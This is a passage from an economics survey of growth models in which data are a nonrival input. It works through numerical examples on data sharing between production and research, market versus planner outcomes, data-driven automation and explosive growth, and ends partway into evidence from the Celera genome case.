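- d_R = 16.13/(0.2 × 9.01) = 8.95
- l_R = 16.13/17.13 = 0.942
- √(0.942 × 8.95) = 2.90

Variety growth falls only from 2.916 to 2.904, but production now uses 0.1/(0.2 × 9.01), or 0.0555, units of data per person instead of 9.03, a 163-fold drop. Since 163 raised to the power 0.1 is 1.66, output is about 40 percent lower for a given number of varieties. Vertical nonrivalry therefore appears to raise the level of output substantially while hardly affecting growth.

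This pattern depends on the unrealistic growth rate. The research gain is so large that research gets 99.4 percent of the data when the two sectors compete for them, and losing the rest barely affects it. A lower ε gives a more useful comparison. For output to grow by 2 percent a year with nonrival data, g_N has to be 0.06. G is then one third, l_R is 25 percent and d is √(0.4333/0.2), or 1.47. This growth requires an ε of 0.06/√(0.25 × 1.47), or about 0.099.

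With the same ε and rival data, g_N is about 0.038:

- G = 0.5 × 0.038/0.09 = 0.211
- d = √(0.311/0.2) = 1.25
- d_R = 0.211/(0.2 × 1.25) = 0.85
- l_R = 0.211/1.211 = 0.174
- 0.099 × √(0.174 × 0.85) = 0.038

Output then grows by about 1.3 percent a year instead of 2 percent, and takes 55 years to double instead of 35. The table also shows the case in which data is used only in research.

| With ε at 0.099 | Output growth per year | Data for research | Data for production | Workers in research |
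|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both uses, nonrival data | 2.00% | 1.47 | 1.47 | 25.0% |
| Research only | 1.67% | 1.18 | 0 | 21.8% |
| Both uses, rival data | 1.27% | 0.85 | 0.40 | 17.4% |

Vertical nonrivalry determines whether using data in production speeds up or slows growth. If the data are nonrival, carmakers' demand for logs brings in more logs for the laboratory, and growth rises from 1.67 to 2 percent. Growth falls to 1.27 percent if the data are rival, because carmakers take logs that the laboratory would have used. The directions of these effects do not depend on the parameters, because an increase in η always raises d for a given research gain and always lowers d_R.

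The level effect is now small, with rivalry lowering output by about 3 percent for a given number of varieties. Less data alone would lower output by about 12 percent, but workers moving from research into production offset most of that loss.

The size of the growth effect is fairly robust to other parameter values. The weight on privacy, κ, does not affect it, since changing κ changes only the value of ε that gives 2 percent growth. With ξ at 0.25 or 0.75 and ε reset accordingly, growth under rivalry is still about 1.3 percent. With η at 0.06, Jones and Tonetti's value, it is about 1.5 percent, because a smaller production use takes less data away from research.

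Vertical nonrivalry can also determine whether there is any growth at all. If data are rival and ε is below about 0.068, research doesn't justify the labour and loss of privacy it requires, so the planner does none. With nonrival data, some research is always worthwhile because the first researchers can use carmakers' records with no further loss of privacy. At an ε of 0.06, output grows by 0.6 percent a year if the sectors can share data and not at all if they cannot.

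### What happens when φ is below 1

All these growth effects depend on a φ of exactly 1. If φ is lower and the population grows at rate n, growth is semi-endogenous again. Because the benefit of consumption is ln c, the planner's d and l_R are constant in the long run, as before, and only the growing population can keep varieties growing at a constant rate:

g_N = n / (1−φ)

The growth rate does not depend on data supply, the weight on privacy or the exponent ξ. Nor does it depend on vertical nonrivalry, since it would be the same if research used a constant fraction of the data instead of all of them. The only contribution of data to growth in output per person is an additional η · n, which arises because all firms share a pool of records that grows with the population. As in Jones and Tonetti's model, this contribution comes from horizontal nonrivalry, and it is the same whether or not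 production and research can share data.

A lower φ also makes research less valuable to the planner. An extra 1 percent of knowledge now fades at rate n instead of lasting forever, because each later discovery takes more effort. For a planner who maximises the well-being of the average person, ρ + n therefore replaces ρ in the research gain.

Vertical nonrivalry still has a sizeable level effect. A realistic example needs a suitable φ. Jones gives a figure of about −2 for the United States, which applies if productivity is proportional to N. In this model, output per person rises only with the cube root of N when σ is 4, so the same evidence implies a φ of about 0.

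Suppose φ is 0, the population grows by 1 percent a year and the other parameters stay the same. Output per person then grows by 0.43 percent a year whether the data is rival or nonrival. With rival data, research gets 29 percent of the records, the stock of varieties is 46 percent smaller than with nonrival data, and output per person is permanently 21 percent lower.

If firms and laboratories in such an economy became able to share data, growth would be higher for a long time. With d and the division of labour at their long-run values, output growth would jump from 0.43 to 0.71 percent a year and then slowly fall back. Only half the gap in varieties would close in the first 70 years.

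The return to the long-run rate may not be smooth. In Le Van and colleagues' model, knowledge also becomes obsolete. When the existing stock of knowledge makes discovery harder overall, research can fall behind obsolescence, and periods of high and low innovation alternate. Their proof requires a special form of the research equation, so it shows only that such cycles are possible.

A φ of 1 is not enough for lasting growth either. Cong and colleagues consider a version in which the harm to privacy rises with the number of firms that use a person's data, because the data can leak from each of them. The planner then keeps N · d² constant, so data per person shrink half as fast as varieties grow. This changes the exponent on N in the research equation from 1 to 1 − ξ/2, which is 0.75 in the example. With a constant population, growth gradually falls to zero.

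### Is φ equal to 1?

Cong and colleagues set the exponent φ to 1, as Romer does, for two reasons. First, they hold population constant to separate the effect of data from that of population growth, and such an economy grows at a constant rate only if φ is 1. Second, models with a lower φ predict zero growth when population is constant, which they consider contrary to fact, although the prediction applies only to the very long run.

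Separating data from population is reasonable, and it can be done with a φ below 1 by holding population constant and comparing levels of output.

When φ is 1, growth depends on population size even more strongly than in Romer's model, where this dependence is already a weakness. In the planned economy with ε at 0.099, doubling the population raises output growth from 2 to 8.3 percent a year, because the planner also shares more data and moves more people into research. The world's population has doubled since the mid-1970s without any such acceleration.

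Jones also objects that the exponent has to take one exact value. With a constant population, growth eventually dies out if φ is 0.99 and accelerates without limit if φ is 1.01. Defenders of φ = 1 can reply that his own theory needs an equally exact assumption, since a population grows exponentially only if births are proportional to its size. Jones answers that people, like dividing cells, do reproduce in proportion to their number, whereas no comparable mechanism makes new discoveries proportional to past ones.

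His most direct evidence comes from computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip grew by about 35 percent a year for roughly fifty years, while the research effort behind it rose 18-fold. If φ were 1, the growth rate should have risen 18-fold too.

Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, a magazine essay, disputes this reading. If new inventions don't reach the market, productivity will grow slowly even if researchers are good at inventing. The essay cites a 2025 paper by Teresa Fort and colleagues, who linked US firms to their patents and found that the average firm's ratio of patents to research spending had risen by 50 percent since 1977, although the figures vary too much to be sure of any rise. Counting only patents that later inventors built on, the ratio had tripled. Meanwhile, the average patent's stock-market value fell, which Asterisk takes as a sign that markets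 reward inventions less than they used to.

These findings count against the view that research has become much less productive, but they give limited support to a φ of 1. If each patent represents one new variety, a constant number of patents per unit of research means that φ is 0. For φ to be 1, patents per unit of research would have to rise in proportion to the number of existing varieties. The findings fit a φ of 1 better if each patent raises potential productivity by a fixed percentage. But growth should then have accelerated as research expanded, so failing markets would need to have offset nearly all of the acceleration. The essay offers evidence that markets work less well than before, but not that the effect is this large.

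## Why markets supply too little data when it has two uses

The growth rates given so far for an economy that uses data in both production and research apply when a planner decides how much data to share. In a market, the supply of data depends on what people earn by selling it. When Cong and colleagues solved their 2022 model with market prices instead of a planner, they found that people sell too little data, too few work in research, and growth is permanently slower. In Jones and Tonetti's model and in the 2021 model of data in research, however, a market with data sales grew as fast in the long run as the planned economy.

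### What people earn from their data

As in Jones and Tonetti's model, the data intermediary makes no profit, so consumers receive everything that producers and research firms pay for data. Because the benefit of consumption is ln c, people sell records until κ · d² equals their data income as a fraction of consumption. In the long run,

κ · d² = (1 − 1/σ) · η + ξ · Γ · g_N / (ρ + g_N)

The first term is what producers pay and the second is what research firms pay. Γ is the fraction of revenue that producers keep as profit after paying for workers and data. The planner's rule was

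κ · d² = η + ξ · g_N / ((σ−1) · ρ)

Both terms are smaller in the market.

### Why the payments fall short

A carmaker that uses more data produces more, but has to cut its price to sell the extra output. With σ at 4, 1 percent more output brings in only 0.75 percent more revenue. The carmaker therefore pays a quarter less for data than the data add to output, which is why (1 − 1/σ) · η replaces η. The same distortion makes consumers in Jones and Tonetti's model sell slightly too little. If research used no data, people here would also supply 87 percent of what the planner wants.

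Research firms pay for data out of what they expect a new variety to earn, which is less than it is worth to society. With 1 percent more varieties, the economy produces about 0.33 percent more, but the owners of those varieties earn profits of only 0.175 percent of output. (Workers get 75 percent of a producer's revenue and data 7.5 percent, so Γ is 17.5 percent.)

A new variety also makes all later research easier, and nobody pays its inventor for that. The inventor's market share shrinks at rate g_N as newcomers arrive. Investors therefore discount a variety's profits at ρ + g_N, while the planner, who counts the lasting addition to knowledge, discounts at ρ. If the number of varieties grows by 6 percent a year and ρ is 3 percent, the difference in discount rates alone cuts an invention's value to investors to a third of its value to the planner.

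Unlike the planner's rule, the market also puts a ceiling on the supply of data. Faster growth means more inventions to pay for, but each loses its market share sooner, so research firms' payments never exceed ξ · Γ, or 8.75 percent of output. Data per person in the example therefore stay below 0.90 however productive research becomes.

The division of labour follows from the same payments:

l_R / l_E = (1−ξ) · Γ · g_N / ((ρ + g_N) · (1 − 1/σ))

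Monopoly pricing also lowers the wages that producers will pay. This alone would push workers into research, and the factor 1 − 1/σ in the denominator raises the ratio by a third. But the low value of inventions lowers the wages research firms can pay by much more. Cong and colleagues attribute part of the shortage of researchers to the shortage of data. By their equations, this part is small. Even unlimited data would raise the share of workers in research only from 9.6 to 10.4 percent.

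### How large the gap is

The first two rows of the table show Cong and colleagues' results. The other two use their equations with ε set to 0.099, the value at which output in the planned economy grows at a realistic 2 percent a year.

| | Variety growth per year | Data per person | Workers in research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner, original example | 2.916 | 9.03 | 94.2% |
| Market, original example | 0.290 | 0.88 | 9.6% |
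| Planner, ε at 0.099 | 0.060 | 1.47 | 25.0% |
| Market, ε at 0.099 | 0.017 | 0.73 | 4.1% |

In the original example, the number of varieties grows a tenth as fast in the market as under the planner. The shortage of data and the shortage of researchers contribute about equally, each cutting growth to roughly a third of what it would otherwise be. With the lower ε, the market supplies half as much data as the planner would, and output grows by 0.57 percent a year instead of 2 percent.

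Actual economies are closer to the market version, so an ε that gives the market 2 percent growth may make more sense. The planned economy would then grow by about 12 percent a year. Better prices for data and research seem very unlikely to raise growth that much, and the result depends on setting φ to 1.

For other values of φ, the planner discounts the gain from an invention at ρ + (1−φ) · g_N, while investors still use ρ + g_N. The two rates are equal when φ is 0, because existing knowledge then doesn't help researchers, so inventors pass on no unpaid benefit. If φ is 0 and population growth is 1 percent in the earlier example, output per person grows by 0.43 percent a year under both the market and the planner. But the market supplies 17 percent less data than the planner would, and output per person is about 9 percent lower. The failure of the data market therefore lowers the growth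 rate of output per person when φ is 1, but only its level when φ is below 1.

### When better use of data slows growth

Suppose carmakers learn to get more out of the same logs, so that η doubles from 0.1 to 0.2. In the original example, the planner's variety growth rises slightly, from 2.916 to 2.922, because the extra logs shared for carmakers' use also reach the laboratory. In the market, growth falls from 0.290 to 0.235. People supply more data (0.99 instead of 0.88), but the share of workers in research drops from 9.6 to 5.6 percent.

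Producers pay for data out of their profits. Workers receive 75 percent of revenue whatever η is, and data receive a share equal to 0.75 · η. Doubling η from 0.1 to 0.2 reduces profits from 17.5 to 10 percent of revenue, which makes new varieties less profitable to invent. If η reached one third, profits would disappear and research would stop.

This finding does not always hold. When ε is 0.099, growth in the market rises with η until η reaches about 0.065, then falls. In such a slow economy, people earn most of their data income from producers, so a small increase in η brings in many more records for research.

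The result also depends on increasing returns inside each firm. Cong and colleagues consider their main findings robust to a production function with constant returns to labour and data together. In that version, however, firms pay for data out of what would otherwise be wages, and profits stay at a quarter of revenue. The model's equations then imply that doubling η raises market growth from 0.378 to 0.434.

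### Subsidies and what a government would need to know

Two subsidies can together restore the planner's outcome, provided that the taxes that finance them don't affect anyone's decisions. One adds a third to producers' revenue, which cancels the effect of monopoly pricing. The other raises what inventors receive to a multiple of the market value of their varieties:

multiple = (ρ + g_N) / (ρ · Γ · σ)

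Here g_N is the growth rate in the planned economy. When ε is 0.099, inventors have to receive 4.3 times the market value. The multiple is 140 in the original example, which has an impossible growth rate.

A government can instead subsidise what firms buy. When ε is 0.099, it would pay 25 percent of producers' data bills, 82.5 percent of research firms' data bills and 77 percent of researchers' wages. The research wage subsidy that worked in the 2021 model would not be enough here, because people would still earn too little from their data.

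To set these rates, a government needs to know how easily buyers substitute one product for another (σ), how much data contribute to production (η) and how impatient people are (ρ). It also needs to know how fast the economy would grow if everything worked well. Nobody can observe that growth rate, and it depends on κ and ξ, which have no reliable estimates. Using the market's current growth rate instead would give a multiple of only 2.2.

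The equations suggest that the government could avoid estimating κ or ξ by continually adjusting the multiple to the current growth rate. The market's long-run conditions would then be identical to the planner's. But the formula still assumes that φ is 1. If φ is 0, the right multiple is 1.43 at any growth rate, so a government that overestimated φ could spend far too much on research.

### When every use costs privacy

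Cong and colleagues point out that when data have several uses, neither consumers nor governments can easily tell which use caused a breach. In the version of their model where the harm to privacy rises with the number of firms using the data, growth declines to zero.

Such a cost undoes only part of the benefit of nonrivalry. When the number of firms doubles, the planner cuts the data that each firm receives by 29 percent, whereas rival data would leave each firm with half as much. Growth also slows gradually, taking about 67 years to halve if varieties initially grow by 6 percent a year and the share of workers in research stays the same. If the population grows, growth in varieties need not fade, and with population growth of 1 percent a year and ξ at one half, it stays at 4 percent a year in the long run. The privacy cost thus turns fully endogenous growth into semi-endogenous growth,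 just as a lower φ would.

The harm might also rise with the number of sectors that use the data. With ε at 0.099, the second use slows growth if it raises the harm by more than about 24 percent in the market economy, or 36 percent under the planner. In the original example, the market economy grows more slowly with both uses than with research alone (0.290 instead of 0.316) even if the harm does not rise, because payments for data reduce profits.

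Jones and Tonetti avoid these problems because they measure the harm by the share of data sold, whether ten firms or a million receive the data. If the harm depended on the amount of data instead, growth in their example would barely change, because people generate only about 0.13 percent more data each year.

Multiplying the harm by the number of firms would have a larger effect. The planner's share of data would then fall with the square root of the number of firms, and long-run growth would be 0.73 percent a year instead of 0.79, halving the planner's advantage over a ban on data sales. Which assumption fits better depends partly on technology. Cong and colleagues mention ways to compute on data without revealing it, which could let more firms learn from the same records with little extra harm.

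### Too little data or too much

Jones and Tonetti found that firms share too little data with each other. Cong and colleagues found in 2021 that research uses too much data, while in the 2022 model people supply too little overall. All three models treat data as nonrival, so their different results must come from other assumptions.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, markets supply too little data mainly because firms own it and fear that sharing it would help competitors displace them. When consumers own the data, most of the shortage disappears, and the rest is due to monopoly pricing.

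In the 2021 model, research firms also underpay for data, but people sell too much because they are much poorer than in the planned economy. This effect depends on θ being above 1. If θ were 1, as in the 2022 model, the effect would disappear and the market would use only about a seventh as much data as the planner.

Overuse also requires a high φ, because the shortage of researchers makes people so much poorer only when φ is high. With θ at 2.5 and the other parameters unchanged, the market uses too much data only if φ is above roughly 0.36. When φ is −2, the figure for the United States as a whole, the market uses about a quarter less data than the planner would. The 2021 finding of overuse therefore seems less reliable than the finding that research is understaffed, which holds in all of these cases.

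Cong and colleagues attribute their disagreement with Jones and Tonetti to the lasting effects of data used in research, but data have the same effects in the 2022 model, which gives the opposite result. The second use of data doesn't cause the shortage in that model either. If only research used data, people in the original example would supply 0.76 units each, while the planner would want 8.99. The gap is so large because φ is 1 and nobody pays inventors for the knowledge they pass on.

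In all three models, markets create too few new products. In Jones and Tonetti's example, the economy has fewer product varieties than the planner would choose, by 5 percent if consumers own the data and 13 percent if firms do. Because the models share this result but differ on whether data use should rise or fall, support for research is easier to defend than a tax or a subsidy on data.

They also share assumptions about the data market that could change the results, such as that the intermediary makes no profit. Ichihashi (2021), in *Competing Data Intermediaries*, shows that nonrivalry can weaken the competition needed to keep profit at zero. People can sell the same records to several intermediaries and collect payment from each. Intermediaries expect this and compete less aggressively for data, so they may make large profits while consumers earn little. If an intermediary in the 2022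 model kept half of what firms pay, people would supply about 30 percent less data, and the subsidies above would no longer restore the planner's outcome.

The models also assume that a person's privacy depends only on that person's own decision to sell. Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan (2020), in *The Economics of Social Data*, study data that help predict other people's behaviour, which can make data cheaper for an intermediary to acquire. For example, if a driver's neighbours have already sold their logs, a company may guess the driver's habits from them, so refusing to sell protects less of the driver's privacy. People may then accept a lower price and sell more than they would if they could all decide together. Low pay for data therefore does not by itself show that people supply too little of it.

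## Data in quality improvement, skills and automation (2023–2026)

In the models up to 2022, data help firms produce more or help researchers invent new products. In later models, data are used to improve existing products, add to people's skills, or train machines to take over tasks from workers. The models of quality improvement still tie long-run growth to population growth or to an assumption much like Romer's φ of 1, but in the models of automation, data and capital together can make growth speed up without limit.

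### The same data in two kinds of research

Liao, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Creative destruction, human capital accumulation, and growth in a digital economy*, divide research into a sector that creates new products and a sector that improves existing ones. An improved product drives the old version off the market, which economists call creative destruction. Researchers can use driving logs to develop a new kind of vehicle or a better version of an old one, and consumers can sell the same logs to both sectors.

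Let N be the number of products and Q the quality of the best ones. The growth rate of Q is proportional to

(d_Q · L)^ξ · L_Q^(1−ξ) / (N · Q)

where d_Q is the data each person supplies to this sector and L_Q is the number of its researchers. Dividing by N · Q means that progress gets harder as products multiply and improve. A similar equation governs the creation of new products.

Output per person is proportional to N · Q. For quality to grow at a constant rate, research inputs have to grow as fast as N · Q, so growth of output per person is

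g = n + ξ · (growth of d)

People supply less data as they get richer, by the same rule as in the 2021 model of data in research. Putting that rule into the equation gives

g = ω · n / [ω + ξ · (θ−1)]

This is the 2021 formula with φ set to 0. With population growth of 2 percent, θ set to 2.5, ω to 3 and ξ to 0.3, output per person grows by 1.74 percent a year. If quality research used no data, growth would be 2 percent, because the number of researchers grows faster than the supply of data.

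Liao and colleagues report faster growth under a planner than in the market. With these parameters, their formulas give quality growth of about 1.6 percent under the planner and 1.3 percent in the market. The gap seems to come from errors in the two formulas. The market equation compares the cost of improving all N products with the reward for improving only one, and the planner's formula leaves the growing number of products out of consumption. With both errors corrected, growth is 1.74 percent under either the planner or the market.

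Sharing data between the two sectors has only a level effect. If each sector could use only a fixed share of the records, data would still grow at the same rate, and the growth formula depends on data only through that rate. The benefit of sharing is also limited because consumers in this model suffer a separate privacy loss for each sector that buys their data.

In an extension, the knowledge that researchers produce from data also helps people acquire skills. Liao and colleagues conclude that this raises output and that an economy can grow quickly with little data. A worker's skills are rival, but any number of people can learn from the same digital knowledge, which outlasts the data used to produce it.

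### Better odds and bigger improvements

In Li and colleagues' model, data affect both how often a firm manages to improve its product and how large the improvement is. A firm with l researchers and a data set D succeeds at a rate of l^b · D^ξ₁, and each success raises quality by an amount proportional to D^ξ₂. The average quality of products therefore grows at the rate

g_Q = h · l^b · D^(ξ₁+ξ₂)

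where h is a constant. Every innovating firm uses the whole of the same data set, which is horizontal nonrivalry. People who develop new products use it too, and the more data they have, the less labour each new product takes. The records lose all their value after one period, but the improvements last.

Growth does not accelerate in the long run as data accumulate. In the benchmark example, b is 0.7 and ξ₁ + ξ₂ is 0.1, so twice as much data would raise quality growth by 7 percent if each firm kept the same number of researchers. But data also make new products cheaper to develop, so there are eventually 10 percent more products, and each has 9 percent fewer researchers, which exactly offsets the increase in quality growth.

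They cancel because Li and colleagues impose a condition on the exponents:

(ξ₁ + ξ₂) / b = ψ / (1−ψ)

In the example, ψ, the weight of data in developing new products, has to be exactly one eighth. Under the model's equations, quality growth would speed up forever if ψ were slightly lower and gradually fade if it were slightly higher. Jones objected to earlier models that relied on the number of product lines growing at exactly the right rate, and the same objection applies here.

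Growth continues even with a constant population because each improvement is proportional to the average quality already reached, which is Romer's assumption again. The economy also grows in the version of the model without data, so data are not the reason for this growth. The weight on privacy does not appear in the planner's growth equation, so greater reluctance to share data lowers the level of output in a planned economy but not its growth rate.

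In a market, the growth rate depends on who owns the data. Firms that own data sell less of it when the risk of displacement rises, whereas consumers ignore that risk. Consumer ownership therefore discourages research if displacement is a serious threat and people care little about privacy. In the simulations, consumer ownership gives faster growth over a wider range of parameters, but the largest gaps favor firm ownership. When ξ₁ + ξ₂ is 0.1, the largest lead in annual quality growth is about 1 percentage point for consumer ownership and 3.6 points for firm ownership. When ξ₁ + ξ₂ is 0.2, the largest leads are 4.9 and 10.1 points. Li and colleagues do not present these figures as estimates for any actual economy.

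### Records from factories and from nature

In Xie and Zhang's model, data from factories and nature speed up long-run growth if they can easily replace consumer data. When the elasticity of substitution between the kinds of data is above 1, the faster-growing factory data come to dominate.

The supply of factory data rises with output per person, with an exponent v, and with the labour that collects and cleans the data, with an exponent u. The long-run growth rate is then

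g = (1 − ξ + u · ξ) · n / (1 − φ − v · ξ)

For example, suppose φ is 0, and ξ, u and v are one half, and the population grows by 1 percent a year. Output per person then grows by 1 percent a year, compared with 0.67 percent if researchers depend on consumer data with θ at 2.5 and ω at 1.5. A richer economy runs more machines, which produce more records for research. But growth is still proportional to the population growth rate, n, so it stops if the population is constant. As in the 2021 model, temporal nonrivalry comes from the knowledge that researchers create with the data.

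### When data replace workers

Data on a task can train a machine to do it. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, model an economy in which output requires many tasks, such as writing software or keeping accounts. People or machines can do each of them:

y_i = l_i + f_i · D_i^η · k_i

Here l_i is the number of workers on task i, k_i is the capital, D_i is the data on that task, and f_i measures how much the task benefits from data. Firms automate a task when machines can do it more cheaply than people. Each unit produced, whether by a person or a machine, adds one unit to D_i.

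Data never wear out in this model, and everyone who performs a task can use all the data on it for free, so data are both temporally and horizontally nonrival. The same data make machines better at tasks they already do and let them do new ones. The model has no research sector, so vertical nonrivalry does not arise. *Heterogeneous Agents in the Data Economy* (2025) is closer to the 2022 model in this respect, since it links data to both innovation and more efficient production.

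The exponent η is between 0 and 1, so returns to data diminish but have no ceiling. Farboodi and colleagues base this on the finding that language models' errors fall as a power of the amount of training data. They assume that a machine's productivity is the inverse of its error rate, possibly raised to some power, and acknowledge that this is a substantial assumption. In the forecasting models, by contrast, even a forecast with no error has a finite value.

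Whether machines take over every task depends on σ, which here measures how easily one task can substitute for another. For two automated tasks,

y_i / y_j = (f_i/f_j)^σ · (D_i/D_j)^(σ·η)

Suppose η is 0.2, the tasks benefit equally from data, and task i has twice as much data as task j. If σ is 0.5, the economy produces 7 percent more of task i than of task j, so task i's lead in data shrinks. If σ is 5.5, it produces 114 percent more, and the lead grows. The dividing line is σ = 1/η, which is 5 in this example.

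When σ is below 1/η, the share of tasks that people do falls towards zero. People who work on a task that machines do badly leave records of how to do it, and these records accumulate until machines can do the task more cheaply. When σ is above 1/η, and tasks differ enough in how much they benefit from data, capital concentrates in the tasks with the most data and people keep a share of the tasks forever.

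When tasks are hard to substitute, wages eventually stop rising, even though the remaining human tasks might be expected to become very valuable. Workers crowd into fewer and fewer tasks, which exactly offsets the benefit of more productive machines. If σ is above 1/η and automation remains partial, wages grow without limit.

### Why the last tasks take so long

The case of identical tasks shows how fast automation proceeds. With every f_i at 1, total output is

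Y = K · D^η + L

and people do a fraction L / (K · D^η + L) of the tasks. Data on each task grow by Y a year. If capital is fixed, the first term eventually dominates, so D grows in proportion to t^(1/(1−η)), and the share of tasks that people do falls in proportion to

t^(−η/(1−η))

With η at 0.2, the exponent is −1/4, so the human share of tasks halves each time the elapsed time grows sixteenfold. If people still did 10 percent of tasks after 20 years on this path, they would do 5 percent after 320 years. With η at 0.5, they would reach 5 percent after 40 years.

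Automation can still be fast at first if the economy starts with a large stock of data. It proceeds at a steady pace and slows only once new data are large relative to that initial stock. People keep doing the last tasks because machines are so inefficient at them that the capital is worth more elsewhere.

### A spillover between two tasks

Data on one task can also help with another, because the tasks share some skills or because a model trained on one does better at the other. Farboodi and colleagues represent this by making each task's productivity depend on a weighted sum of the data on all tasks.

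Suppose half of all tasks are software work and half are bookkeeping, with η at 0.5 and σ at 3. At first, one machine (a unit of capital) does each software task and one worker does each bookkeeping task. Each software task has 100 units of data and each bookkeeping task has 1. A machine therefore produces √100, or 10, units of software a year.

The economy has ten times as much software as bookkeeping, so a unit of software is worth only 10^(−1/3), or 0.46, units of bookkeeping. A machine that writes software thus earns as much as 4.6 bookkeepers. It moves to bookkeeping only when it can do the work of 4.6 bookkeepers, but with one unit of data it can do the work of only one.

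After t years, a machine produces 10 + t/2 units of software, or it could instead do the work of √(1+t) bookkeepers. Moving it from software to bookkeeping would be worthwhile only if it could do the work of (10 + t/2)^(2/3) bookkeepers. After 100 years, it could replace 10 bookkeepers but would need to replace more than 15. Without a spillover, bookkeeping is never automated.

Now let a tenth of the software data be useful in bookkeeping. The effective data on bookkeeping become

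1 + t + 0.1 · (10 + t/2)²

After 14 years this is about 44, so a machine could do the work of 6.6 bookkeepers, which is just enough. The table shows how the date changes with the strength of the spillover and with how much software work learns from its own data.

| Software data useful in bookkeeping | What software learns from its own data | When machines start bookkeeping |
|---|---|---|
| None | As above | Never |
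| 10% | As above | After 14 years |
| 20% | As above | After about 4 months |
| 10% | Four times as much | After 102 years |

In the last row, the spillover is as strong as in the second, but machines are so productive at writing software that it is better to keep them there. Better learning within one field can therefore delay automation elsewhere, as Farboodi and colleagues also find in their simulations.

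They prove that spillovers eventually lead to full automation whatever the values of σ and η, provided that data from every task reach every other task, directly or through a chain of intermediate tasks. In their simulations, spillovers increase the extent of automation, but automation still slows in the long run.

The market also directs data collection inefficiently, because producers ignore the value of today's records for later production. In a simplified economy without workers or spillovers, if σ is below 1/η, a planner would initially put more capital than the market does into tasks with little data, to remove the bottleneck sooner. If σ is above 1/η, the planner would favour the tasks that already have the most data.

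### How output can become infinite

So far the stock of capital has been fixed. In that case, data keep raising output forever, but growth slows. With η at 0.2, the growth rate eventually approaches 0.25/t, which is 0.5% a year after 50 years. If instead capital accumulates and data are fixed, the economy grows at a constant rate at best. Diminishing returns to capital no longer stop growth as they do in the Solow model, because machines can do the work that would otherwise require more people.

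When both accumulate, each makes the other grow faster. Suppose people save a fraction s of output. Once the economy is large, the capital stock is close to s · D, so the data equation becomes

dD/dt = s · D^(1+η)

Data now grow more than in proportion to their own stock, and the solution reaches infinity at a finite date T. Until then, output grows at the rate

(1+η) / (η · (T − t))

With η at 0.2, an economy on this path that starts out growing by 3 percent a year would be growing by 6 percent after 100 years and 12 percent after 150, and its output would become infinite after 200. Output would become infinite after 100 years with η at 0.5, and after nearly 600 with Jones and Tonetti's earlier value of 0.06. Wages still stagnate, so almost all the gains go to the owners of capital.

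William Nordhaus derived a similar explosion in 2021, but he assumed that capital productivity grew exponentially on its own and that capital could easily replace labour in the economy as a whole. In Farboodi and colleagues' model, data improves the machines, and the result holds even if tasks are poor substitutes. Their proof assumes identical tasks, an assumption they regard as mostly a simplification.

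Output cannot be infinite, so some assumption must fail before date T. Output can still explode if data lose value over time. If data lost 5 percent of their value a year, the equation would gain a term of −0.05 · D, but D^(1+η) outgrows this loss once D is large enough. Even data that lasted only one year would be enough, because output would then be proportional to K^(1/(1−η)), which rises more than in proportion to capital. With durable data, the explosion starts from any initial position, but with perishable data it may not start if the economy is too small. Durability matters more when capital is fixed, because data that wear out then reach a ceiling and automation stops before it is complete.

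The assumptions about capital and returns to data are more important. If the productivity of machines had a ceiling, the economy would grow at a constant rate at most. Explosive growth also requires that nearly every input can accumulate. If production also needs land or some other fixed resource, with a weight of 1−a in a Cobb-Douglas production function, output grows explosively only if a · (1+η) is above 1. When η is 0.2, a fixed resource with a weight of more than 17 percent prevents the explosion, and when η is 0.06, a weight of 6 percent is enough.

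### Tasks that are hard to automate

Assuming identical tasks also rules out the possibility that a few tasks resist automation and hold back everything else. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) study such tasks, which they call weak links, in a model where σ is below 1. If σ is one half and software accounts for 2 percent of costs, unlimited free software would raise output by only about 2 percent, because the other tasks would still limit production.

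Jones and Tonetti first apply the model to past growth in the United States and find that the productivity of capital at a given task has risen at least 3 percentage points a year faster than that of labour. The main benefit of automation is therefore that it shifts tasks from people to machines, which improve faster. Markus' Academy's summary of a talk by the two economists, *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), attributes around half of past growth to automation. This accounting depends on the assumption, given in Jones and Tonetti's slides *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), that the tasks machines take over are on average those with the highest labour costs.

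Their model of the future also allows an explosion if capital benefits enough from the stock of ideas, so they accept the possibility that Farboodi and colleagues describe but disagree about its timing. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth accelerates only after machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links, which delays the large gains.

How long the delay lasts depends heavily on the assumed pace of automation. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites results from Jones and Tonetti's paper in which output is 4 percent higher by 2040 and an explosion might become detectable some time after 2100. In that paper's fastest scenario, however, annual growth reaches 13 percent by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). Bayesian Investor expects annual growth of at least 30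 percent by then, because automation may come earlier than that scenario allows.

In Farboodi and colleagues' model, data gradually remove weak links. People keep working on tasks that hold back the economy, and their work generates the data that later automate those tasks. This requires the work to leave records that machines can learn from. Today AI companies often have to pay lawyers, doctors and other experts to produce training data separately. Farboodi and colleagues expect this problem only at the start, and their main model assumes that every task benefits at least somewhat from data.

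If some tasks were never automated, the outcome would depend on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Suppose only people could do 5 percent of tasks and σ were one half. Even with unlimited machine output in all other tasks, total output could not exceed 400 times what the same workers would produce without machines. The level of output could rise enormously, but growth would eventually stop unless the number of workers or their productivity kept rising.

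## Evidence from data that found second users and second uses

In the automation models, every producer can learn from every record for free, and in the 2022 model, carmakers and laboratories can use the same logs. In practice, a second user may not get access to the data or may have no staff available to analyze it. A few economists have studied cases where access to existing data changed for reasons largely unrelated to the data's usefulness, and measured how much people then discovered or produced.

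### Human genes under contract

The human genome, which Jones and Tonetti count as data, provides a test of horizontal nonrivalry. The publicly funded Human Genome Project began in 1990, and from 1996 its laboratories posted new sequences online within 24 hours. In 1999 a private firm, Celera, began sequencing the same genome. It stopped in 2001 with an incomplete draft that included 1,682 genes the public project had not yet reached, about 6 percent of known genes. Celera controlled access to these genes until the public project sequenced them again in 2002 or 2003.

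Academics could use Celera's data for non-commercial research but could not pass them on. Drug companies paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, and anyone who wanted to sell a product based on one of the genes had to negotiate a licence. Customers paid even though they knew the same sequences would soon be free.

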